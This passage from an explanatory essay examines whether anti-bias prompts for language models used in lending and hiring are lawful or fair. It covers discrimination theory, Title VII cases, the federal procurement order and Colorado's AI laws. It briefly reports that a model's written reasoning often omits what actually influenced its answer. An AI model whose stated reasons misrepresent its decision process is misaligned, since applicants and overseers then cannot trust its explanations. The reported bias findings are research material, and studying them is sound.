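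The order applies only to government purchases. Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

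The truth-seeking principle requires difference awareness, since a model can't draw the Founding Fathers accurately if it ignores race. The order's definition of DEI is harder to apply to anti-bias instructions. It includes discrimination by race or sex, so telling a model not to discriminate seems consistent with the order. But it also includes the concept of "unconscious bias", so Tamkin and colleagues' prompt warning Claude 2 about its own biases might raise questions in a federal contract, even though its purpose was equal treatment.

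The order tells officials to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's standing instructions or similar documents. On that reading, the sentence that turns "pedestrians" into "diverse pedestrians" is a bigger problem when it is hidden than when it is disclosed.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed rules in December 2025. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), required agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Agencies need to extend the guidance to image generators only "where practicable", so the rules are weakest for the kind of product that supplied the order's main example. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticised the memo for letting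 vendors evaluate themselves.

The order remains in force, but agencies are applying it differently. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff guidance that describes both principles as ones agencies must enforce. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, adopted softer requirements after companies objected. Its new contract clause, which took effect on October 19, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on ideological judgments, and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models factual and objective (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

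The clause still lets the government test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that that phrase could mean very different things to different people. The Pentagon has kept the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's October 20 memo calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract language. Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and the General Services Administration has not yet made its clause a formal regulation.

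### Should anyone sort people by race?

To decide whether a bank should consider an applicant's race, people appeal to competing ideas of what makes discrimination wrong. Facts can't settle that question the way they can settle who signed the Declaration of Independence.

The model in the earlier example gives the baker a 54 percent chance of a loan and an otherwise identical white applicant 62 percent. If it didn't know their race, it would give both 60 percent. One bank tells the model to discount race, and it gives both men 60 percent. Another bank tells it to favour Black-owned businesses, and it gives the baker 66 percent and the white applicant 60. The model uses the baker's race in both cases, at the first bank to cancel its effect and at the second to give him an advantage.

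The anti-classification view is that institutions should not sort people by race or sex, even for good reasons. Its supporters argue that nobody earns or chooses their race, that official sorting encourages people to keep thinking in racial terms, and that officials are poor judges of which racial preferences are harmless. On this view, the advantage of six points is clearly wrong. On a strict reading, the correction is also wrong, because the model sorts the baker by race as soon as it treats "Black" as a reason to add points. On a looser reading, only the final decision has to be free of race, so the correction is acceptable if the model really does reach 60.

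The best reply is that once the model has read the baker's race, a strict ban on using race to correct the eight-point gap would preserve a racial disadvantage. A supporter of the ban can answer that the bank should have deleted the mention of race beforehand, which is good advice when the bank can do it and the rest of the file doesn't reveal the baker's race.

In *The American Civil Rights Tradition* (2003), the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel point out that the principle against classifying people by race doesn't specify which practices count as classification, so someone has to decide. Few people object when the police circulate a description of a suspect that mentions race, or when a census asks about it. Balkin and Siegel argue that judgments about which practices harm a group's standing have shaped which ones count. If so, whether a model's correction counts as "sorting"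 depends partly on whom the correction helps or harms.

### Should the group's standing matter?

The anti-subordination view holds that discrimination is wrong because it entrenches a group's lower standing. Owen Fiss gave an influential version of this view in a 1976 article on the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Segregation and affirmative action both classify people by race, but Fiss distinguished them by their effect on a group that had long been kept at the bottom of society.

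On this view, the correction is justified because it removes a penalty from a Black applicant. The extra six points can also be justified if loans to Black-owned businesses help narrow a wealth gap. But if the owners couldn't repay the loans, they would be worse off, and the preference would do nothing for the group's standing.

The anti-subordination view gives a less obvious answer when the model is biased in favour of the disadvantaged group. Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit favoured Black candidates. Returning those models to the blind baseline would lower Black candidates' chances, and someone who cares mainly about the group's standing has no clear reason to want that. An instruction to discount race is therefore neutral between groups, unlike the anti-subordination view.

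Critics of taking race into account in lending object most forcefully on behalf of the white applicant, who may never have gained from anyone's prejudice and gets little comfort from an improvement in another group's average position. Supporters reply that any rule for allocating loans disappoints somebody, and that leaving old disadvantages in place also harms people, who are harder to identify. That reply justifies accepting some harm to individuals, but it doesn't show that a language model is a good way to decide who should bear it, since the model can't identify who has benefited from past injustice.

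### Demeaning someone

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the philosopher and legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that drawing a distinction between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, which means treating them as having less moral worth from a position of enough power to put them down. Some distinctions demean nobody, such as a school principal seating pupils on the left or right of a hall by surname. Seating them by race is demeaning even if the seats are equally good, because of what racial separation has meant in the United States. In Hellman's view, whether the seating is wrong depends on what it expresses, not on the principal's motives or the harm to the pupils.

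By this standard, it is hard to see the correction as demeaning, because it gives the baker the chance his finances would have earned him anyway. But how the model discounts race still matters. It might also discard the fact that he chaired a Black business association, as in the Birmingham study's examples of "invisibilization". The bank would then be treating his leadership as worthless because it took place among Black people, which comes much closer to demeaning him.

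The extra six points probably don't demean the white applicant, since a small preference for Black-owned businesses doesn't imply that white people are inferior. He can still have other grounds for complaint. Some critics of affirmative action would say that the preference demeans the baker by implying that he couldn't have succeeded without it. Hellman's test requires judging what the policy means in its social setting, and people who disagree about affirmative action will often disagree about that too.

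Hidden discrimination is a harder case for Hellman. Suppose the six-point penalty goes unnoticed for years, so that applicants lose loans but none feels insulted. Hellman can answer that people can be insulted without knowing it. That works for a banker who secretly marks down Black applicants. It is less convincing for a pattern in a model's calculations that nobody chose or knew about, where the obvious complaint is about the lost loan and not about a message. If the bank demeans its applicants by not bothering to check for bias, then the wrong lies in its neglect, and a bank that tested its model carefully but missed the bias would have demeaned no one.

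### Treating someone as an individual

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson locates the wrong of discrimination in how the decision-maker thinks about the person. *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) describes two ways of failing to respect someone. One is to give their interests less weight than other people's. The other is to fail to treat them as an individual, by neglecting evidence of how they have shaped their own life or by assuming they can't choose differently from others in their group.

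Eidelson does not rule out all generalisations about groups. An insurer may use a statistic about young drivers if it also gives proper weight to what it knows about the individual driver. Whether the bank respects the baker therefore depends on whether it pays attention to his three years of profits and his record of repaying debts. A correction for race respects him if it removes a distraction and leaves that evidence in place. It fails to do so if the model avoids anything connected with race to the point that it stops distinguishing his application from weaker ones, as happened with the small models that accepted or rejected everyone when Nguyen and Tan told them to be fair.

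A fixed bonus for being Black looks more suspect, because it doesn't depend on anything the baker has done. But if the model weighs both applicants' records fully and then adds six points, it hasn't neglected the evidence about either of them. The white applicant could still argue that the bank gives his interest in a loan less weight. The bank could answer that it values both men's interests equally and has a further reason, unrelated to their worth, to support Black-owned businesses. If sincere, that answer is consistent with Eidelson's account, which therefore doesn't rule out every racial preference.

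A language model may not respect or disrespect anybody, but people at the bank chose the model and wrote the instruction, and we can ask whether they took the applicants seriously. It is harder to explain in terms of disrespect what is wrong with a careful bank that harms a disadvantaged group. Suppose the bank reads every file closely, gives full weight to each person's record, and then subtracts a point from Black applicants because race slightly improves its forecast of who will repay. It has considered them as individuals and bears them no ill will, yet most people would call this racial discrimination and think it wrong. Eidelson can say it is wrong because of its effects on Black borrowers, but that explanation no longer depends on disrespect.

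## Is an anti-bias instruction itself disparate treatment under US law?

A US employer that subtracted a point from every Black applicant's score because race improved its forecasts would break the law, even if it read their files respectfully. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employers with at least 15 workers. Other statutes govern loans and university admissions, but Title VII cases deal most directly with employers who tried to correct an unequal result.

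An instruction that only requires a model to treat people equally is unlikely to violate Title VII by its wording. Legal problems arise when an instruction calls for a preference, or when a model responds to a neutral instruction by giving one.

### What Title VII prohibits

The central ban on disparate treatment, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". It protects every individual, so a white man can rely on it just as a Black woman can. An employer can occasionally justify hiring by sex, religion or national origin as a genuine requirement of the job, but the statute has no such exception for race.

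Since Congress amended Title VII in 1991, an applicant can win by proving that race was "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors contributed. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) explains that a separate provision limits the remedy if the employer proves it would have made the same decision anyway. A court can then order the employer to change its practice and pay legal fees, but it can't award damages or the job.

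The applicant could rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a correspondence test of the employer's model, and doesn't need a document in which the employer admits using race. The Supreme Court rejected a direct evidence requirement in such cases in 2003, and the EEOC then dropped its guidance requiring such evidence.

Federal law is looser on age. A separate statute requires an applicant to show that age was decisive, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that employers may favour older workers over younger ones. Overcorrecting for bias against older people therefore carries much less risk under federal law than overcorrecting for bias by race or sex.

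The 1991 amendments also wrote disparate impact into the statute, but they bar employers from using business necessity as a defence against a claim of intentional discrimination. A firm that told its model to favour one race could not defend that instruction by showing that its hires performed well.

Another amendment bans employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on "employment related tests" on the basis of race or sex. Bent imagines a city with data showing that a written exam predicts success for white firefighters and a field test predicts it for others. The city still may not weight the written exam at 75 percent for one group and 25 percent for the other. Courts have allowed an exception for physical fitness tests, so an employer can require 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women if the two standards are equally demanding.

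It isn't clear that a model's score for a résumé counts as a test. Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), suggests that it might not if the model uses historical information like that on a résumé rather than answers to set tasks. Grading a coding exercise is closer to testing, so an employer who uses a model for that has more reason to worry about this ban.

### What the Supreme Court has added

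*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) established the disparate impact doctrine. A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate, and the company hadn't shown that they were related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII can prohibit such practices even if they are neutral on their face.

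In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an employer's attempt to avoid such a claim. New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters. On the captain's exam, 64 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5 percent each of Black and Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant's exam, all ten people eligible for immediate promotion were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well sued.

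The Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. Rejecting the exam results because the highest scorers were white was disparate treatment, even if the city meant well, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates wasn't enough, because the exams could still be job-related. But the Court accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

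In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. An employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who was attracted to men, has made sex decisive. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Sex doesn't have to be the only or main cause of the firing.

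The opinion also rules out a defence based on group averages. An employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine may treat women and men equally as groups, but has discriminated against both Hannah and Bob. Likewise, an employer whose model treated individuals unequally, like the bakers and florists in the earlier example, couldn't defend those decisions by showing that the group averages were equal.

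*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended race-conscious admissions as Harvard and the University of North Carolina practised them. The Court reasoned that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants because of race is a disadvantage for others. It applied the Constitution and Title VI, which covers institutions that receive federal money, and did not rule on Title VII. Universities may still credit what an applicant writes about how race affected their life, if the credit is for a quality such as courage or leadership.

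The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) made it easier for members of majority groups to pursue discrimination claims under Title VII. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and then lost her existing post to a gay man. Lower courts rejected her claim because she hadn't shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The justices unanimously held that Title VII doesn't require this showing, and sent the case back without deciding whether the department had discriminated.

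### Did race cost the applicant the interview?

Suppose an accounting firm has a model score applicants out of 100 and interviews everyone who gets at least 70. One applicant is a white man whose file states his race. The table gives his score under several prompts, next to the score for a Black man whose file is otherwise identical.

| Prompt | White applicant | Black applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Race removed from the file | 69 | 69 |
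| Race stated, no instruction | 72 | 66 |
| Race stated, an instruction that works perfectly | 69 | 69 |
| Race stated, an instruction that overcorrects | 67 | 73 |
| Race stated, a request to favour Black applicants | 69 | 74 |

The white applicant loses his interview under the perfect instruction, because he would have had 72 points without it. Whether he lost it because of his race depends on the comparison. Bent proposes removing the race-aware part of a system and running it again. If the applicant then succeeds, he has strong evidence that the employer's use of race was decisive. The white applicant has a case under that test. The test in *Bostock* changes the applicant's race instead, and he has no case under it because he would still have 69 points and no interview if he were Black.

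The *Bostock* comparison is more convincing here. Running the model without the instruction shows that the instruction mattered, but the extra three points he loses were a product of his race. Kim discusses a similar case in which supervisors have consistently underrated Black employees and a designer removes the supervisors' evaluations from the training data. White employees may become less likely to be promoted, but in Kim's view they were never entitled to an unfair advantage.

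The applicant's best reply is that everyone in New Haven got the same result too, since nobody was promoted. The trial judge relied on this to find that the city hadn't acted on the basis of race, but the city still lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. Equal results are evidently not a complete defence if the employer chose them because too many white people were succeeding.

But New Haven's exam asked every candidate the same questions, and there was no evidence that the same answer got a different mark when a Black firefighter gave it. The accounting firm's model does something much like that kind of unequal marking when it scores identical files 72 and 66. An instruction that stops this is a way to comply with the ban on disparate treatment, whereas New Haven was trying to avoid liability for disparate impact.

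The timing of the instruction also matters. If the firm writes it before opening applications, the firm looks like an employer designing a fair test. If the firm scores everyone, dislikes the racial mix of the shortlist, adds a sentence about bias and scores everyone again, it looks more like New Haven in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. An applicant who had been told of his place on the shortlist before the rescoring would have an especially good argument.

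Kim objects in general to comparing results with and without a race-aware component. An ordinary machine-learning system has no single correct version that existed before its designers thought about race, and removing one person from the training data can change someone else's result. This is less of a problem for prompts, because the firm can delete one sentence and run the same model on the same file. But it would need many runs, and it would need to compare the deletion's effect with that of some harmless rewording, because small changes in wording also change a model's answers.

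### Applying the law to the four instructions

An instruction to ignore race is the easiest to defend. It mentions race only to tell the model to give it no weight, so it is better evidence of intent to treat people equally than of intent to discriminate. If the instruction works, changing an applicant's race does not change the outcome.

The applicant most likely to have a complaint is one whose leadership of a Black business association is removed along with the mention of race, because they lose points for a race-related reason. Title VII does not require an employer to disregard leadership because it took place in a racial or religious organisation. Even the 2023 admissions decision lets universities credit qualities that applicants have shown through their experience of race.

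The instruction "Do not discriminate" roughly restates the statute, so it would be strange for a court to treat it as evidence of an unlawful motive. Its ambiguity is still a practical risk, which Tamkin and colleagues reduce by warning against discrimination in either direction.

Karvonen and Marks's instruction to look for arbitrary requirements raises a narrower problem because a model may apply it inconsistently. Dropping an unnecessary requirement for every applicant is roughly what *Griggs* requires of employers. But if the model waives the requirement only for women, a man rejected for lacking the same qualification can show that his sex made the difference. A model that reads one file at a time cannot ensure that it treats the next applicant the same way.

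To follow a simulated-ignorance instruction in this example, the model may have to subtract three points from the white applicant's score and add three to the Black applicant's. A strict judge could call this adjusting scores on the basis of race, which Title VII bans for employment tests. The firm could answer that the ban was aimed at race-norming, which means grading people of different races by different standards, and that its model's adjustments are meant to apply one standard.

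The firm has a better answer if the model produces only one score, because there is no earlier score to adjust and nobody can be certain whether the model compensated for race or disregarded it. If the firm first collects ordinary scores and then asks the model to revise them knowing each applicant's race, it creates the kind of record that the ban on adjusting test scores describes. The firm could avoid the argument by redacting the files.

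A group-conscious instruction, such as "We want to hire more Black accountants. Take this into account", is very likely disparate treatment unless the firm has a special justification. Suppose the model scores a white applicant 69 and an otherwise identical Black applicant 74, and the cutoff for an interview falls between the two scores. The white applicant would have got the interview if he were Black. The instruction is also direct evidence that the firm intended race to count.

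The firm might try to limit his recovery by showing that it would have rejected him anyway, since he also scores 69 when race isn't mentioned. He would answer that the model would have given him 72 without the preference. The provision's test is what the employer would have done "in the absence of the impermissible motivating factor". That wording seems to favour the firm, because his score of 72 also depended on race.

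The special justification is a valid affirmative action plan. The Supreme Court approved voluntary plans in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). According to Bent, a plan must address an obvious imbalance in a traditionally segregated job, must not unnecessarily harm other workers or bar them from advancing, and must be temporary if it reserves a set number of places. A one-sentence instruction in a prompt, written without any analysis of the workforce, would be unlikely to qualify. Even a valid plan can't override the ban on adjusting test scores.

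Some instructions are hard to classify, such as Gerszberg and colleagues' request for both unbiased evaluation and diversity. An applicant would argue that this was a request for a preference, and the company would point to the word "unbiased". If the model then favoured women, the company's emails about the prompt could matter more than the prompt itself.

### A neutral instruction with an overcorrected result

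Suppose the accounting firm wrote only "Do not discriminate", and the model gave the white applicant 67 and the Black applicant 73. Ganguli and colleagues' largest model overcorrected similarly. The white applicant can easily show that race made a difference, and after *Ames*, being white doesn't add to what he must prove. But he would have difficulty proving discriminatory intent.

Disparate treatment requires a discriminatory intent or motive. Bent discusses a thought experiment by the law professor Charles Sullivan, in which an employer tells a computer only to pick good employees and it starts selecting by race or sex because these correlate with success. It is not clear that the employer intended anything. Bent argues that a race-aware instruction is different because a person deliberately introduced race into the process. By the same reasoning, an instruction to avoid discrimination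 doesn't supply the missing intent.

Sullivan thinks the statute could apply to the employer anyway. It prohibits failing to hire someone "because of" race and, separately, classifying applicants in a way that deprives them of opportunities because of race. Neither provision mentions a state of mind. But courts have read intent into them for decades, so an applicant who relied on Sullivan's reading would be asking for a change in the law.

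The firm's position would get worse if it learned what the model was doing. If an audit shows in March that the prompt favours Black applicants by six points, and the firm is still using it in September, a jury could infer that the firm wanted the preference. That inference isn't automatic, because, as Kim notes, merely being aware of a selection process's racial consequences is not disparate treatment. But this rule fits a neutral test with unequal results better than it fits a model that the firm knows scores identical files differently.

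The applicant might also use the model's written reasoning as evidence. If a human recruiter had written, as Grok did, that an applicant's minority status "adds diversity value", it would be powerful evidence that race was a motivating factor. A court would have to decide whether it can attribute a model's stated reasons to the employer. A reminder in the reasoning not to consider race is much weaker evidence. Reasoning that never mentions race doesn't rule out discrimination, because a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer.

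A disparate impact claim would not require proof of intent. The U.S. Code refers to a practice that causes a disparate impact "on the basis of race" and doesn't specify which race must be disadvantaged. If the prompt substantially lowered white applicants' selection rate, the firm would have to show that the practice was job-related, and it is hard to see how an unintended bonus for race could be. *Ames* was about disparate treatment, so it doesn't settle whether white applicants can bring disparate impact claims, but its reasoning helps them.

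A neutral instruction can also harm the people it was meant to protect. In Nguyen and Tan's hiring task, telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate raised its bias score by 137 percent, and adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised it by 141 percent. Black applicants harmed in this way would face the same question about intent, and the firm's good intentions would be relevant to it.

When Kim reviewed the law in 2022, there was no case law on whether a designer may take race into account to remove bias from an algorithm. The best-known lawsuit over hiring software is against Workday, which sells such software to employers. Gao and colleagues describe the suit as the first federal class action to challenge these tools under existing discrimination statutes. The case concerns how the software screened applicants, so it may clarify who is responsible for a model's decisions without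 deciding whether a prompt can be discriminatory.

### Is awareness of race already discrimination?

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that existing law does little about biased algorithms. The bias is usually unintentional, so it isn't disparate treatment, and an algorithm that predicts performance well may satisfy the business necessity test. They also warned that *Ricci* might make it harder for an employer to fix the problem. An employer could therefore be liable for correcting a bias that was itself lawful.

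Bent explains that an employer that builds race into its algorithm to prevent an unequal outcome needs a strong basis for believing it would otherwise be liable. But if the uncorrected algorithm predicts job performance, the employer probably has a good defence, and so lacks that strong basis. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion, which makes disparate-impact claims easier to defend against, would make that basis even harder to establish.

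Bent was writing about algorithms that employers train to predict who will be a good employee. A general-purpose language model hasn't learned from the accounting firm's records, and the firm may have no evidence that a score of 72 predicts better work than a score of 66. Without that evidence, the firm would find the uncorrected scores harder to defend, which gives it a stronger basis for correcting them. It would also have to explain why it was using the scores at all.

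Bent argues that any race-aware fairness rule is disparate treatment on its face, which the employer must then justify, most plausibly as affirmative action. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) saw similar dangers under the Constitution, which binds public bodies. University admissions cases had come to require individual consideration and forbid fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose, and computer scientists' methods for making algorithms fair often consist of such weights.

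Ho and Xiang looked for a solution in a different set of cases, on government contracts. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, explains that these cases have long permitted explicit preferences by race and sex, such as contracts set aside for particular businesses. But a public body can use such preferences only to remedy discrimination for which it bears some responsibility. FinRegLab's *Affirmative Algorithms*, a summary of their paper, says the adjustment has to be calibrated to that responsibility. A city with a documented history of excluding Black firefighters might qualify, but a company that has just bought a chatbot and suspects it is biased has no comparable history to remedy.

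Kim thinks these scholars should ask whether the employer has discriminated at all before they look for a justification. Courts don't treat it as discrimination when employers collect data on race or try to attract more diverse applicants. Deborah Hellman has also argued that it is an overstatement to say the law forbids using race in algorithms. Some uses are probably unlawful and others are not.

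The order of the questions can affect whether employers look for bias. If every race-aware correction is presumptively unlawful, a cautious employer may prefer not to look, since it couldn't safely fix any bias it found. Under Kim's approach, the employer needs a justification only if the correction treats somebody worse because of race.

### Designing a system and deciding a case

Kim's clearest examples of lawful awareness come from the design stage. One is a healthcare algorithm that selected patients for extra help by predicting their medical spending. Black patients tended to receive less care than equally sick white patients, so their spending was lower and the algorithm underestimated their needs. Researchers showed that predicting chronic illness instead would greatly reduce the disparity. They had to compare patients by race to discover this, but the new algorithm could select patients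 based on their illnesses.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool shows why the comparison is necessary. According to Stanford HAI, the tool wasn't given applicants' sex, but it learned that the company hired few engineers from women's colleges and marked down applications that mentioned them. Engineers wouldn't have found the problem without looking at the effect on women. Removing such a penalty for everyone is very different from giving each woman extra points.

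At the other extreme, Kim accepts that an employer would probably break the law by selecting a fixed share of the top scorers from each racial group, because it would be sorting applicants by race to reach a numerical target. Bent notes that some methods fall in between. A computer can try thousands of race-neutral rules until it finds one that passes the four-fifths test, but this search may begin to resemble a quota.

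The line between design and decision is therefore useful but not decisive. A racist designer could use data on race to find close proxies for it, then build a system that excludes Black applicants without reading their race. In *Bostock*, the Court imagined a job application with one box for applicants who are either Black or Catholic. An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box is discriminating, even if it deliberately avoids learning any applicant's race or religion.

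Kim also defends some uses of race at the moment of decision. If unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not among Black ones, an algorithm given the defendant's race can interpret the housing record correctly. The effect on a defendant then depends on housing as well as race, and it doesn't always favour one group. Kim argues that this shouldn't count as disparate treatment, which is an optimistic reading of the law, at least for employment. A white defendant whose unstable housing counts against him can argue that his result would have been different had he been Black. An employer who treated exam results this way would be in the same position as Bent's city, with its two sets of weights.

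An employer who tests ten prompts on invented résumés and picks the one with the smallest racial gap is using race to design a system. *Ricci* allows something close to this before a test is given, and the choice does not seem to injure anyone. The model given that prompt then reads a real applicant's race and may adjust the score because of it, which would be using race to decide an individual case. An anti-bias instruction can therefore be lawful in its design and still produce an unlawful decision. The edit that Karvonen and Marks made to their models' internal activity is easier to defend on this point because it applies the same formula to every applicant.

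### How much the 2023 decision changes

Most of this scholarship predates *Students for Fair Admissions*. The decision most weakens arguments that a diverse student body or workforce can justify a preference, and it appears to confirm Ho and Xiang's warning about admissions cases. A university that told a model to add points for race would now face serious legal difficulty, even if race were only one factor among many.

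The solution Ho and Xiang proposed has also become harder to use. Their central idea survives, because the Court still recognised an interest in remedying specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination. But within weeks, a federal judge in Tennessee relied on the decision to stop the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain minority groups were disadvantaged when they applied to a contracting programme. The judge found that a general history of discrimination in an industry wasn't enough to justify the presumption.

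The 2023 decision affects private employers less directly. It didn't overrule *Weber* and *Johnson*, which interpret Title VII. But Justice Gorsuch, in a separate opinion joined by Justice Thomas, pointed out that Title VI and Title VII use essentially the same language about discrimination because of race, and at least some justices seem ready to reconsider those precedents. If a majority adopted Gorsuch's view in an employment case, employers could lose the affirmative action defence that Bent considered most promising.

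Kim's argument about design holds up better. Harvard and North Carolina gave weight to individual applicants' race, whereas Kim mainly defends changes that apply to everyone. In February 2024, the Court declined to hear a challenge to a selective public high school in Virginia, leaving in place an appeals court decision that upheld the school's new admissions rules. The school had adopted them partly to diversify its intake, but it didn't tell admissions staff any applicant's race. The Court doesn't endorse a result by declining to hear a case, and Justices Alito and Thomas dissented, but the 2023 decision has not so far made it unlawful to choose a neutral rule with its racial effects in mind.

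## Can a law against unequal outcomes avoid demanding unequal treatment?

In 2024, Colorado required companies to guard against discriminatory effects in the AI systems they build or use. The US Justice Department and xAI, which makes Grok, argue that this duty pushes companies to treat people differently by race. Whether it does depends largely on what else a company can do when it finds an unequal outcome.

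### Colorado's duty of care

The Colorado act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and several other services. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours someone because of a protected attribute, so it covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Each violation carried a penalty of $20,000.

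The definition excluded a company's testing of its own system for discrimination and its use of a system solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

If the baker's bank had learned that its model penalised Black applicants, it would have had to address this. But adding an instruction that put Black applicants ahead of otherwise identical white applicants would have created a new risk of algorithmic discrimination, because the definition protected people of every race.

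xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, before the act took effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains six constitutional claims, which concern free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The equal-protection claim centres on the diversity exemption. According to xAI, a developer could leave its model alone and risk liability for any disparate impact, or build a system solely to increase diversity and escape the duty. xAI argues that a state needs a very strong justification for rewarding one kind of racial preference, and the act contained no findings about past discrimination.

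This reads a lot into the exemption. Expanding an applicant pool usually means getting more people to apply, perhaps by advertising at more colleges, and scoring those applicants is a separate task. But the wording was loose, and a bank that approves more Black-owned businesses has arguably expanded its pool of customers. The act also left "historical discrimination" undefined, and xAI asks whether it included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century.

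xAI also argues that every way of meeting the duty would require changes to Grok's training data, internal structure or fine-tuning, and that these are expressive choices protected as free speech. One of its own examples doesn't fit. The complaint cites Tamkin and colleagues, who changed only the prompt, and one of their most effective prompts warned Claude 2 against discriminating in either direction. xAI could answer that a state shouldn't edit its prompts either. But that objection would apply just as well to a law requiring strict colour-blindness, so it doesn't show that Colorado was demanding preferences.

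The complaint warns that developers might "incidentally overcorrect" and cause the discrimination the act was meant to prevent. It cites the Supreme Court's Harvard decision rather than any test of a model, but the experiments with GPT-4.1 and with Anthropic's law-school admissions prompts show that the worry is reasonable.

It is less reasonable to assume that a model is neutral by default. xAI describes Grok as answering only to evidence and reason, but when Arcuschin and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast university applications, it often counted minority status as a plus, even though the prompt didn't mention diversity. Developers can't know whether their models treat people equally unless they test for it.

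### "Demographic calibration"

The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and that it exempted some discrimination in favour of diversity. Deleting the exemption could have met the second objection, but the first applies to any law against unequal outcomes.

*xAI v. Weiser*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case, quotes the department's argument that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The department reasons that a business monitoring its model's results will inevitably find disparities and, fearing liability, will adjust the model until they disappear, even though no court has ruled them unlawful.

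The act didn't require that last step. It covered only unlawful impact, and a gap in outcomes is lawful if the business can justify the practice behind it. It also required reasonable care rather than equal results. The department's best point is that a company can't be sure of these protections until a court has applied them. A bank that can't predict what a judge will accept may decide that equal approval rates are the easiest way to protect itself. It has less reason to do so if justified gaps are easy to defend, or if it has a fair way of narrowing the gap.

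No court has decided the question. A magistrate judge paused the case on April 27 at the parties' request, before Colorado had filed an answer. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to implement the law. Weiser can't begin enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request, and he can't later pursue violations that occurred during that period. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. As of November 16, no request for an injunction appeared on the docket.

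### Colorado's replacement law

Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The diversity exemption is also gone, so xAI would need new grounds for its equal-protection claim.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, and mainly gives people information and a way to object. If a model materially influences the bank's decision to refuse the baker a loan, the bank must explain within 30 days what role the model played. The baker can correct factual errors in his data and ask a person to review the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the model and enough information to understand the main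 factors behind its output.

The reviewer could easily miss discrimination, because a plausible reason for refusing one applicant, such as the debt ratio Claude mentioned, doesn't show how the model would have treated another. A correspondence test could show this, but the law doesn't require one.

The law requires records that could matter in a dispute about an anti-bias instruction. A developer that sells a model for such decisions must describe the model's known limitations and risks, which would plausibly include a tendency to overcorrect. The bank must keep records for three years, and these may include "documentation of material mitigation changes". Adding "Do not discriminate" to the prompt could be such a change. A dated record would show whether the bank wrote the instruction before it saw any applications or after it disliked the results.

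Unequal outcomes can still lead to liability under Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws. Under the new act, using automated technology is no defence, and courts must divide fault between the developer and the business according to how much each contributed. A developer isn't liable if the business used its model in a way the developer neither intended nor advertised. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

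Developers therefore still have a reason to test for bias, even though the specific duty is gone. The pause in the xAI case restrains only the attorney general, so it doesn't protect them from private discrimination suits. The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a public hearing on the draft for October 26.

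### The June opinion on federal law

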